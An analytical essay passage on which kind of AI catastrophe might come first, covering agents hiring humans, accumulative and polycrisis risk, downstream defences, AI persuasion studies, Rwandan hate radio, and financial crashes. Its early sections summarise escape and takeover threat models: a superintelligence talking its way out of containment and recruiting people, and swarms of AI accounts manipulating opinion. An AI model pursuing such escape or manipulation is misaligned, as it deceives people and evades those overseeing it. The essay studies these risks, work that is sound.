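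Amodei's own timeline puts digital danger first. In a later essay, he wrote that Claude Mythos Preview had shown that the risks to cybersecurity were very real, and that "biological risks may soon follow". *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports his warning in September 2026 that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (Chivers, 2026) quotes an AI safety expert who spoke that month of a possible "'Mythos' moment for AI and Bio", which implies that biology had not yet had one.

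But even if AI makes digital catastrophes possible first, a physical one might still happen first. If digital catastrophes occur at an average rate of 0.1 per year, a three-year head start gives only about a 26% chance of one before AI makes physical catastrophes possible. Panjabi is watching for three signs of that change: someone without advanced training using AI to solve laboratory problems that used to need an expert, an order to a DNA supplier or automated laboratory that contains a dangerous AI-generated sequence, and proof that AI has greatly reduced the hands-on experience such work requires.

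## The case against sorting harms by how physical they are

Several writers on AI risk give reasons to doubt that disasters should be sorted by the physical action they need, an assumption shared by those who expect a digital disaster first and those who expect a biological or armed one. An AI system might get people to do the physical work for it. Harms might also build up and combine, so that no single event counts as the first catastrophe. And knowing the physical steps in an attack may be more useful for deciding where to defend than for judging which disasters to fear.

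### People can supply the hands

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) distinguished between dangers that come from a machine's body and those that come from its thinking. A "robot hazard" comes largely from a robot's physical capabilities. His example is a driverless vehicle that carries missiles and can launch them on its own initiative. An "artificial intelligence hazard" comes mainly from the program's "cognitive sophistication" rather than from whatever actuators (parts that act on the world, such as motors and valves) the system can use initially.

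Bostrom imagined a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human, that at first could only exchange text with the people guarding it. It might hack or talk its way out, then persuade other people to act for it or take over robotic arms, and use those people or arms to develop new technologies. On the scale of physical actuation, it would start at the lowest level and could finish at the highest. Anyone who ranked AI systems by the equipment attached to them would put this one among the safest. Bostrom added that a system would have to be very advanced to pose a significant threat in this way.

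Sienicki and Sienicki give a similar answer to the objection that "AI has no body", but they claim less. They treat a robotic body as one channel of influence alongside software, communication networks, organizations and human operators. Even a system that only produces text can have large effects without escaping, because its users can act on what they read. They cite experiments in which language models chose and used software tools, but caution that these do not show that a model could reliably run critical infrastructure. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the much stronger claim that a superhuman AI could begin with little more than an internet connection and get people to act for it until it had machines of its own.

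In 2026, AI agents began to hire people. The clearest case is Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that Andon Labs opened as an experiment. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, the owners gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff, though it made mistakes with their schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders. Fortune (2026) reports that Luna hired two full-time workers, and that an agent at a café run by the same company advertised for a barista, screened résumés, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers. Andon Labs legally employs the shop workers and guarantees their pay. The case shows that an AI agent can handle recruitment for lawful work with a company behind it, but recruiting for something harmful would be a much harder test.

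RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents search for people by skill, location and price, give them tasks and pay them. More than 776,000 people had signed up by the site's own count, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). But there is much less evidence of people doing work for AI agents. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) covers the 303 job advertisements that were publicly visible on 20 February. Of these, 99 had come through channels built for software. The number posted by AI agents could be lower or higher, because people can use the same channels and agents can use the ordinary web page. The advertisements had drawn 50,953 applications, but the site listed only 37 as completed, and 35 of those had no record of anyone filling the job.

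Reports about individual jobs conflict. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* describes an agent that was helping to run a convention and paid someone to deliver beer when supplies ran low. But a blog post by Artificial Studio (2026) says Eva Wolfangel, a journalist for the German newspaper *Die Zeit*, investigated the site and found that the stories of AI agents hiring people there were untrue. This account is second-hand, but it is a reason not to rely on any single anecdote.

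Defenders of the division can reply that people are slow and unreliable at carrying out physical tasks for an AI, and that they may refuse or report what they see. When Reece Rogers, a reporter for WIRED, offered his services on RentAHuman for $5 an hour, no agent approached him. After he began applying for jobs, an agent offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing materials to Anthropic's office. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*. At Andon Market, one employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, as MENA Startup Digest's *Andon Labs AI Agent Recommends First Employee Firing at San Francisco Store* reports.

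The risk of exposure also grows with the number of helpers. If a harmful plan needs 20 people and each has an independent 10% chance of reporting it to the police, the chance that nobody does is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If each has only a 1% chance of reporting it, that figure rises to about 82%.

The reply therefore depends on how much the helpers understand. Mehta and Deshkumar point out that workers on RentAHuman see a description of their task but not its purpose. They cannot reliably tell who is hiring them either, since the site labelled 300 of the 303 posters as human, including all 99 that had used the software channels. The site could do some of the checking. When the researchers applied seven simple screening rules to the advertisements, the rules flagged 52 as possible abuse, with one false alarm.

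The scale of physical actuation can account for human helpers if analysts rate the whole plan. A plan that needs 20 people to do physical work belongs on the third level or higher, even if the AI system behind it started with only text. Bostrom's argument is a stronger objection to rating AI systems by what they are connected to than to rating whole plans. It would also weaken this reply if a system became so persuasive that hardly anyone refused to help or reported it.

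### Harms that build up and combine

When we ask which catastrophe will come first, we assume that catastrophes are separate events. Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, challenges that assumption for existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. Under what she calls the decisive hypothesis, the danger is an abrupt, large-scale event caused by a superintelligence. She quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who defines an existential catastrophe as "a single decisive event". Under her own accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

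The two hypotheses also differ in how damage spreads. A superintelligence could reach almost every important system at once. In the accumulative case, many AI systems each disrupt one part of society, and the disruptions worsen one another as they spread to connected parts.

The event that triggers a collapse can be a poor guide to its cause. Suppose a country can absorb a shock of 100 units, and years of scams, outages and political distrust reduce that capacity by ten units a year. After five years the country can still absorb a shock of 45 units, because its limit is 50, but after six years its limit is 40 and the same shock overwhelms it. Historians could date the collapse to the day of the shock, even though the years of decline before it would explain most of what happened.

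Kasirzadeh sets her scenario in 2040, after AI has spread disinformation, put many people out of work and made markets unstable. A cyberattack then cuts power across three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust any source of information cannot agree on what to do, riots break out, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The trigger is digital, since the attackers only send commands to machines that are already connected, but the wars that follow are physical. An analyst who classified the disaster as "cyber" would miss the disinformation and unemployment that made it unrecoverable.

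Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She answers that today's world is far more connected, and gives COVID-19 as an example of a local crisis that became global. The pandemic is good evidence that crises spread quickly, but it does not show that the damage would be permanent.

Adam Bales's *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025) focuses on how harms interact. In his model, AI will cause several distinct harms that together do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone, enough to cause or constitute an existential catastrophe. For example, people whom inequality has already alienated might be more likely to believe disinformation.

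He defends the second claim mainly by arguing that some harms weaken society's ability to deal with all the others. He describes four ways this could happen:

- Unemployment and inequality could cause unrest and weaken the state.
- Repeated emergencies could exhaust institutions, as COVID-19 left British hospitals with little spare capacity at its peaks.
- Wealthy people could buy protection for themselves and so have less reason to act.
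- Disinformation could leave people unable to agree on what the problem is.

This kind of interaction can make it hard to classify a catastrophe as informational or biological. Suppose an engineered disease would kill 600,000 people in a country where most people trust health officials. False stories about the vaccine would kill nobody without the disease. If the two arrive together, and 500,000 more people die because they refuse the vaccine, the toll is 1.1 million. The event passes the experts' threshold of a million deaths only because of the combination, so calling it only biological or only informational would leave out a necessary cause.

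Bales aims only to show that the danger is plausible enough to investigate, and he does not say how likely it is. He sets aside ways in which AI could strengthen society's defences. He also concedes that harms can interact in helpful ways, as when a dramatic accident leads governments to regulate AI more carefully.

The best reply to both authors is that a threat model has to be specific enough for people to know what to watch for, and a hospital or a central bank can do very little with "society is becoming more fragile." Kasirzadeh anticipates the complaint that cumulative effects are too complex to track. She answers that recognizing the complexity helps people design better monitoring, and she proposes a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole system. But she leaves open which warning signs would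 show that a society was close to its limit, and how to set that limit. Until someone answers those questions, specific events are easier to monitor than cumulative effects.

The question of what comes first still makes sense under the accumulative hypothesis, because Kasirzadeh's scenario has a trigger that someone could date. Bales's model is harder to fit, since it allows interacting harms to amount to a catastrophe without any final triggering event. An analyst can partly accommodate both views by tracking separate events and recording how much earlier harms had weakened the defences against each one. Bales recommends that people who build threat models pay attention to interactions within and between models.

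### Where to defend and what to fear

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the main defences against misuse belong "downstream" of the model, where attackers try to use its output. They think training a model to refuse harmful requests will always be a weak defence, because harm depends on context that the model often lacks. For example, a request for a persuasive email could come from a marketer or from a criminal trying to steal passwords, and the model has no way to distinguish them. Training it to refuse more of these requests would stop some criminals but also turn away honest users.

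Email filters, browser warnings and staff training avoid this problem because they work whether a person or an AI wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor extend the point to other kinds of misuse. They would counter cyberattacks by strengthening programmes that find and fix software flaws, which AI can also help defenders do. They would also focus on the stages at which people buy materials and suppliers screen orders to counter biological attacks.

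In the limiting-step argument, a physical step is an obstacle to the attacker. Narayanan and Kapoor see it as a place where a government or company can add a check. If one attack has six physical steps and another has none, the first offers six places to intervene. But that doesn't settle which attack is more dangerous, because six steps that nobody checks might stop fewer attackers than one good filter.

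The two authors returned to the subject in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. They compared AI with nuclear weapons, which governments have been able to keep from spreading widely partly because enriched uranium is hard to obtain. AI models have no such physical bottleneck, and they estimate that the models anyone can use are at most a few months behind the best. They therefore think restricting models would gain a little time, but would rather improve the screening of DNA orders, track dangerous materials and ask trusted experts to test these safeguards for gaps.

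They expect AI to change the economy slowly, because organizations take time to adopt it, but they also concede that attackers don't have to wait for organizations to adopt it. They list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the poorly defended systems that face real risk. In the early years of the internet, they recall, 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites and search engines before defenders caught up. A first catastrophe could happen during a similar gap, even if downstream defences eventually proved good enough.

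Downstream defence is also harder on some pathways than on others. A biological attacker has to obtain materials and equipment, and each purchase gives someone a chance to notice. Spreading a false story requires no such purchases. Moderators can use AI to spot coordinated campaigns, as Narayanan and Kapoor suggest, but few chances to stop the story remain once people believe it and repeat it to their friends. The number of physical steps does therefore matter to what we should fear. When an attack offers few later chances to stop it, more depends on the model's safeguards and on preparations made beforehand.

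However, a highly physical pathway can still leave few chances to intervene, as when an army has already deployed armed drones. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, so their case for downstream defences does not cover weapons already in place.

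## Can false information alone cause mass death or ruin?

An informational attack is easy to start, but to cause a catastrophe in the strict sense, it must do its damage solely by changing what people believe. The strongest evidence that mass media can push people into killing comes from a radio station that operated decades before AI propaganda.

### Radio in the Rwandan genocide

From April to July 1994, extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority led a campaign to wipe out the Tutsi minority, and between 500,000 and a million people died. The radio station RTLM, which Hutu hardliners had set up the year before, called for the extermination of the Tutsi and presented it as self-defence. It also made clear that the government would not punish the killers.

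It is harder to show that RTLM's broadcasts caused violence than that they called for it. The station's founders may have put their transmitters where people were already inclined to attack Tutsi, in which case villages with good reception would have been more violent anyway. To address this problem, David Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, used terrain maps and radio software to predict how much of each Rwandan village could pick up RTLM. He then compared villages within the same district, adjusting for their distance from the transmitter, their altitude and how hilly they were. The remaining differences in reception were largely due to chance, such as whether a hilltop stood between the village and the transmitter. Reception was unrelated to the other village characteristics he could check. A second station, which did not call for genocide, had no effect on violence.

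He measured participation by the number of people local courts later prosecuted, about 509,000, and attributed roughly 51,000 of them, or 10%, to the broadcasts. Much of the effect was indirect. Among militia members and their accomplices, he attributed about 6,000 participants to reception in their own village and another 16,000 to reception in neighbouring villages.

These figures count participants, not deaths. If deaths rose in proportion, the station would account for 50,000 deaths, or 10% of the lowest estimate of the toll. That is about a thousand times the threshold in the Californian and New York laws, but a twentieth of the million deaths in the expert study. The true share could be higher, because the station accounted for more than a quarter of the militia participants, and militias probably did most of the killing.

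*Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, by the political scientist Scott Straus, gives radio a smaller role. His research came before the 2014 study and criticized the popular belief that radio drove the genocide. He argued that RTLM probably did not reach large areas where killing took place, and that violence did not reliably start earliest where people could hear it. Most of the killing happened in April, whereas the most inflammatory broadcasts on record date mainly from mid-May onwards. Straus also surveyed 210 convicted perpetrators. None named radio as the main reason for taking part, and most said somebody had recruited them face to face. When he asked directly whether radio had led them to join the attacks, about 15% said yes. He concluded that radio had a "marginal but real impact", and said much the same in a later version of his work, *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio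 and Violence?* (2019).

The two accounts disagree less than they seem to. If the broadcasts explain 10% of participation, the remaining 90% has other causes. Both researchers also describe a similar process, in which radio influenced a limited number of local leaders, who then recruited others in person.

In *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, Danning (2018) challenges the 10% estimate. He points out that Yanagizawa-Drott measured where people could receive the station, not whether they listened. In the median village, only a tenth of the area had a signal. Danning also found that including reception data did not improve the model's predictions of violence in villages left out of the fitting. A real effect can be too small or uneven to improve predictions, so his test weakens the estimate without refuting it.

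Even if the estimate is right, it does not show what false information can do alone, because RTLM had the backing of a government, an army and armed militias. The station warned that Hutus who refused to kill would be treated as enemies, and the threat was credible because militias and soldiers did kill thousands who opposed the genocide. Its promise that killers would go unpunished was also accurate at the time. Some listeners were therefore responding to true information about who held power. An anonymous AI-run account could repeat the station's lies, but it could not protect anyone from the police.

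### From vaccine intentions to deaths

False information might also kill by leading people to refuse protection from an existing danger. Loomba, de Figueiredo and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the impact of COVID-19 vaccine misinformation on vaccination intent*, tested part of this process in a randomized trial in the United Kingdom and the United States in September 2020, before any Covid-19 vaccine was widely available. According to a University of Washington summary, 54.1% of British and 42.5% of American participants said beforehand that they would "definitely" accept one. Loomba and colleagues found that misinformation reduced these people's intent to be vaccinated by 6.2 percentage points in Britain and 6.4 in the United States.

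The trial randomly assigned who saw the misinformation, so it is good evidence that the misinformation changed people's answers. However, participants saw only five social media posts, and Heidi Larson, one of the researchers, acknowledged in Imperial College London's *Exposure to misinformation could make people refuse a COVID-19 vaccine* that the study could not replicate a real social media platform. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, reviewed this trial alongside others and concluded that the average effect on intentions was small.

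An intention is also several steps away from a death. Suppose that a country has 50 million adults, all of them see the false posts, and three million stop being certain that they will get vaccinated. If two million of those get vaccinated anyway, one million remain unprotected. If half of them catch the disease, and one in 200 of those dies who would have lived with the vaccine, the posts have caused 2,500 deaths. If only a tenth of adults see the posts, the figure falls to 250. (All of these numbers are invented.)

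Either toll would exceed the 50-victim threshold in the state laws, although those laws do not cover deaths caused by persuasion. A million deaths would require a far deadlier disease or a far more convincing lie, and the lie would still be only one of the causes.

### How well AI persuades

RTLM broadcast the same words to everyone, whereas a chatbot can answer each person's objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much conversations with chatbots change political views, in three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for about nine minutes with one of 19 AI models, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers told the model which side to argue for. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

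A March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions by about 12 points compared with the control group. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move them by 16 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. Conversation was 41–52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, but tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point.

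The models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims. In the most persuasive combinations, about 30% of those claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. But inaccuracy doesn't seem to have made the claims more convincing. When one model was told to make information up, it made more false claims and became no more persuasive.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues, and paid them to prepare. AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Its advantage came from speed and volume. When the researchers limited a model to human message length and typing speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Among the people being persuaded, the feeling that their partner had lied was almost unrelated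 to how many of the partner's claims were false.

The same team contacted participants again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the shift produced by AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the debaters and other human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect. Anyone who wanted to keep a population misled would probably have to keep talking to it.

A changed opinion does not always lead to action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to persuade people to sign real petitions. In the larger of two experiments, the conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the approaches that changed the most minds did not produce the most signatures, and the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause. Signing a petition is easy,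 so the result is weak evidence of whether AI could persuade someone to refuse medical treatment, let alone attack a neighbour.

Propaganda that calls for violence may likewise work best on people who already agree with it. Danning cites research that found Nazi radio increased denunciations of Jews where antisemitism had long been strong and reduced them where it had been weak.

### Getting people to listen

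The people in these experiments were paid to take part, whereas a propagandist first has to get people's attention. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) divide persuasion into receiving a message and then deciding whether to accept it. They estimated that persuading one American voter with a chatbot would cost $48–74, including the cost of getting the voter's attention, compared with $100 by ordinary campaign methods. Even so, they thought campaigns could reach large numbers of voters much more easily with ordinary methods, because few voters would choose to discuss politics with a chatbot.

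The second step has become easier since then. In that study, chatbots were about as persuasive as campaign advertisements. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested seven more recent models and found that they outperformed the advertisements. But better models do not remove the first step. The conversations with debaters and AI lasted a median of 14 minutes. An AI system could write its side of such conversations at almost no cost, but holding one with each of ten million people would take about 2.3 million hours of their attention, which it could not force them to give.

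Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, describe a possible way around this obstacle. They warn of "swarms" of AI-controlled accounts that maintain identities over time, join online communities and coordinate with one another. These could make a fringe opinion look like the majority view. Since people often adjust their opinions to those around them, a swarm might influence them without long arguments. In the extreme case, it could destroy trust in courts and electoral commissions until the public accepted a postponed election. That would be closer to political ruin than to mass death, though authoritarian lock-in would count as catastrophic on the expert study's scale.

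Schroeder and colleagues call these pathways conditional. Their main historical example is Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues argue that AI can overcome the cost and slowness of the human staff who ran the campaign. But if the campaign was limited because most people never saw the posts, or saw them and did not care, producing more posts quickly and cheaply would achieve little.

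Sceptics emphasize that second possibility. *Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) argued that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown. A summary by the Oxford Internet Institute gives two of the paper's reasons: nobody had shown that AI would make false content more persuasive, and most people ignore targeted messages. The persuasion experiments have since undermined the first reason, at least for conversations, but not the second.

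Elections in 2024 gave the sceptics more support. For the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan, who favour defences downstream of the model, examined every case in a worldwide collection of AI use in that year's elections. Schneier quotes their findings in *Deepfakes and the 2024 US Election*. Half of the uses were not deceptive, and the deceptive content would have been cheap to make without AI. They concluded that the demand for misinformation matters more than the supply. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that one of the best-known deceptions, a robocall imitating Joe Biden's voice, took 20 minutes and $1 to make. But AI did not drive two of the most prominent false stories before the presidential election, about immigrants eating pets and about the federal response to hurricanes. Simon and Altay (2025) also found, in *Don't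 Panic (Yet)*, that traditional sources of influence had mattered more than AI.

This evidence is stronger on fake videos and recordings than on swarms, because a collection of known cases will miss accounts that nobody has recognized as artificial. The models of 2024 were also weaker than those that beat the debaters. For the midterm elections of November 2026, the number of AI-generated advertisements, or the money campaigns spent on them, shows only how much voters may have seen. To learn how many votes changed, researchers would have to compare voters who saw the advertisements with similar people who did not.

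A small effect could still decide a close election. If one candidate leads by 0.4 points, persuading 0.3% of voters to switch sides reverses the result, because each switch changes the gap by two votes. The outcome might be disastrous, but the damage would come from what the winner did in office and would be hard to trace back to the lie.

### A false alarm that reaches a few people

Someone who wanted to start a war with a lie would need to convince only a few people who control weapons, not a whole population. These people are already paying attention because their job is to watch for warnings.

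On 13 January 2018, a worker at Hawaii's emergency management agency sent a false alert to phones across the state during a drill. It warned of an incoming ballistic missile and told people to take shelter. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones. AI had no part in the mistake. The alert terrified many people but did not lead to mass death, because taking shelter is seldom fatal.

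Hawaii's 2018 false missile alert is better evidence about how corrections work than about whether a false warning could start a war, because military commanders had their own means of detecting missiles and knew within minutes that none was coming. A government that believed a similar warning might have to decide whether to strike back in less than the 38 minutes it took to correct the alert, since a long-range missile takes only about half an hour to fly between continents. If the government launched its weapons, a correction would come too late.

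A war would be purely informational in the strict sense if a false belief was its only cause. Such a war is the clearest way one lie could quickly cause a million deaths. It would also depend on weapons a state had already built and made ready, much like an attack by drones that an army already owns.

Independent checks are the main protection. Suppose a false warning has to pass three checks and has a one-in-100 chance of passing each (these numbers are invented). If the checks are independent, it passes all three once in a million times. If they all rely on the same source, it could pass all three once in 100 times. AI could make false evidence more convincing, and it could also make several checks fail together if analysts in separate offices asked the same model whether a recording was genuine. Hoaxes that move share prices raise a similar problem in financial markets.

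### Why the cause would be hard to establish

Mass persuasion is limited mainly by attention and belief, so AI adds most when it holds someone's attention or wins their trust. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), a study of people who make political content with AI, reaches the related conclusion that whether such content spreads or resonates depends heavily on its social context.

False information usually does damage slowly, because beliefs have to spread, last and lead to action. This gives health officials or electoral commissions time to respond, if people still trust them. But they can't always count on having that time. In Rwanda, most of the killing happened within weeks once armed groups had begun to mobilize, and a false alarm could leave only minutes to respond.

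False content is often easy to find while it spreads, but its effects are hard to measure. Yanagizawa-Drott could estimate the effect of RTLM only because hills kept its signal out of some villages, and researchers still disagree about his result. A story that spreads online leaves no such boundary between people who could and could not have seen it. Investigators would also have to show that one campaign was responsible and that the harm would have been smaller without AI. The latter is hard to show when a person could have made the same content cheaply. AI-generated falsehoods could therefore cause the first AI catastrophe without anyone being able to prove it.

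## Can markets and banks fail faster than people can step in?

The effects of a single false message are easier to trace in financial markets than in politics, because exchanges log the time and price of every trade. Markets also show how much damage a faulty program or a frightened crowd can do before anyone intervenes. The four incidents below show how fast finance can fail and how well its safeguards work, although as far as anyone knows, today's kind of AI played no part in them.

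| Incident | Time to the worst point | Size at the worst point | What stopped it | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, 6 May 2010 | About 15 minutes | Nearly $1 trillion off American share values | A five-second pause in futures trading | Most of the sudden fall, within about 15 minutes |
| Knight Capital, 1 August 2012 | 45 minutes | A loss of more than $460 million | Staff shut down the faulty system | Very little |
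| Associated Press hoax, 23 April 2013 | About three minutes | $136 billion off the S&P 500, an index of large American companies | Denials from the news agency and the White House | Nearly all of it, within minutes |
| Silicon Valley Bank, 9 March 2023 | One day | $42 billion withdrawn | Regulators closed the bank the next morning | Every deposit, but nothing for shareholders |

### How the four incidents unfolded

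The staff of two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reconstructed the flash crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). At 2:32 p.m. an investment firm began selling about $4.1 billion of futures, contracts whose value followed the S&P 500. Its program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-speed traders bought the contracts and resold them to one another, which raised the volume and so made the program sell faster. In one 14-second stretch, these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more than before.

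An automatic safeguard at the Chicago exchange then paused trading for five seconds, and buyers returned. By that time the disruption had reached individual shares, some of which sold for a cent and others for $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices far from those of minutes earlier.

Knight Capital, a large American share-trading firm, could not undo its losses in this way. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician failed to copy new software to one of eight servers. When the market opened, an obsolete program on that server kept sending orders without registering that it had already filled them, and 212 customer orders led to more than four million trades. Staff had received 97 automatic emails about the error before the opening, but nobody treated them as an alarm. After trading began, staff made the problem worse by removing the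 new software from the seven servers that were working. No automatic control compared the firm's growing positions with its capital. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, since the firms on the other side had traded in good faith. Investors rescued Knight with $400 million a few days later.

The 2013 hoax came closest to a purely informational harm, although it began with hackers taking over the Associated Press's Twitter account. They posted that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Some trading programs read headlines automatically and may have sold first, but it is uncertain how much of the market's fall they caused. Reuters put the loss at $136 billion, but this was a loss on paper, and only people who sold during those few minutes lost money permanently.

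Silicon Valley Bank had a real weakness, because it had put its customers' deposits into long-term bonds that lost value as interest rates rose. On Wednesday 8 March it announced a $1.8 billion loss on bond sales and a plan to raise money. Many of its customers were start-ups with the same investors, who warned them to move their money. Customers withdrew nearly a quarter of all deposits on Thursday, and the bank expected requests for another $100 billion on Friday, according to the Federal Reserve's 2023 review of its own supervision. Customers of Washington Mutual took more than a week to withdraw $16.7 billion in 2008. The American deposit insurer first estimated that Silicon Valley Bank's failure would cost its fund $20 billion, which falls in the gap between "severe" and "catastrophic" on the expert study's scale.

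### Circuit breakers, deposit guarantees and emergency loans

A circuit breaker is a rule that halts trading when prices fall too far. In 2010 the American market-wide rule required a fall of at least 10%, so the flash crash, at about 9%, did not trigger it. Today a 7% fall in the S&P 500 halts trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall halts it again, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. Separate limits pause trading in individual stocks. A halt gives people time to find out whether bad news is true or a program is broken, but if the news is true, the halt only postpones the fall.

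A trading halt can also speed up a fall, because investors who expect a halt want to sell before it starts. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. On the rule's fourth day, the market hit both limits within half an hour of opening, and regulators dropped the rule that evening.

Deposit guarantees address the reason people run on a bank, which the economists Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig explained in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (1983). Suppose a bank owes $1 to each of 100 people and owns loans that will repay $100 in time but would fetch only $80 if sold immediately. If everyone asks for their money today, the first 80 people get it and the last 20 get nothing. Even a customer who thinks the bank is sound should therefore withdraw if others are about to. A credible guarantee removes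 that incentive, but the American one covers only $250,000 per customer at each bank, and about 94% of the deposits at Silicon Valley Bank were above the limit. The government protected all of the bank's deposits on the Sunday after the run.

A central bank can also lend cash against a bank's bonds so that the bank need not sell them at a loss, but the bank must first move the bonds to where they can serve as collateral. Silicon Valley Bank had arranged little of this borrowing in advance, had not tested it in 2022, and could not move enough bonds in time. After it failed, the Federal Reserve offered other banks loans of up to a year against the full face value of their bonds, even when the market price had fallen far below it.

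### How AI could weaken the brakes

Jon Danielsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, has developed the most detailed argument that AI will make financial crises more severe. In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (2024), Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann reduce an institution's decision in a crisis to two options, to run or to stay. Whoever runs first gets the best price, so institutions have reason to act fast. AI systems with similar data and goals will tend to choose the same option. That calms the market if they all stay, but if they all run, a crisis that used to take days or weeks could take minutes or hours. Danielsson and Uthemann therefore expect AI to make markets quieter most of the time but crashes worse.

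They add that AI has few financial crises to learn from. A typical rich country has one about every 43 years, and each differs from the last. A model might perform well through years of ordinary trading and still have no reliable basis for its choices in a crisis.

This is a theoretical argument, and people can herd without AI. The customers of Silicon Valley Bank heard the same warnings from the same investors and acted together. But software could remove the delay. On that Thursday, somebody at each company had to hear the news, decide and log in, and the end of the banking day gave regulators a night to prepare. If AI agents managed company cash, as the Federal Reserve's Michael Barr fears, they could send most of the withdrawals within minutes, and instant payment systems run through the night.

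The same agents could also make runs less likely. A company's agent might spread the company's cash over enough banks to keep each deposit under the insurance limit, so the company would have no reason to join a run. Which effect is larger depends on what companies tell their agents to do before a crisis begins.

Danielsson and Uthemann want the authorities to build their own AI systems and set up emergency lending that starts automatically, because committees cannot meet fast enough. Automatic lending would solve the timing problem that Silicon Valley Bank had. It would also give traders a known trigger to anticipate, as the Chinese circuit breaker did.

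### Algorithms that collude without agreeing to

Software from different firms can also end up acting together without sharing a supplier or exchanging messages. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues demonstrated this for shop prices in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). They simulated two competing firms, each run by a simple learning program that chose one of 15 prices in every round. The program began by trying prices at random, kept a running estimate of how profitable each one was after any given pair of previous prices, and gradually settled on the best. The researchers measured collusion as

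Δ = (profit reached − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

so that 0 means full competition and 1 means that the firms do as well as a single monopolist.

Δ was usually between 0.7 and 0.9, so if each firm would have earned $100 under competition and $200 under monopoly, each program earned $170–190. To find out why, the researchers forced one program to cut its price. The other cut its own price in response, and both returned to high prices over the next few rounds. Without being given a strategy, the programs had learned one that punishes undercutting.

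*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), by Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji, moved the experiment to a simulated securities market. Several learning programs received private information about an asset's value and traded on it alongside traders who bought and sold for unrelated reasons. When informed traders compete, they trade heavily and the price soon reflects what they know. The programs learned to trade less, which kept the price wrong for longer and earned them more than competition would have.

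The programs reached that result in two ways. When there was little random trading, a large price movement revealed that someone had traded too aggressively, and the programs responded by trading aggressively themselves. When random trading hid such behaviour, they still held back because a few early losses had taught them all to avoid aggressive trades. The researchers call this second mechanism "artificial stupidity".

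Neither experiment produced a crash. Both used much simpler programs than today's language models, in small artificial markets, and the pricing programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to reach stable behaviour. The results still suggest that a regulator who checks that firms use separate models and do not communicate could miss a market in which the models have learned the same habit. The punishment strategy could also cause sudden moves, since one price swing could make many programs change their behaviour at once.

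### What the authorities warned of in 2026

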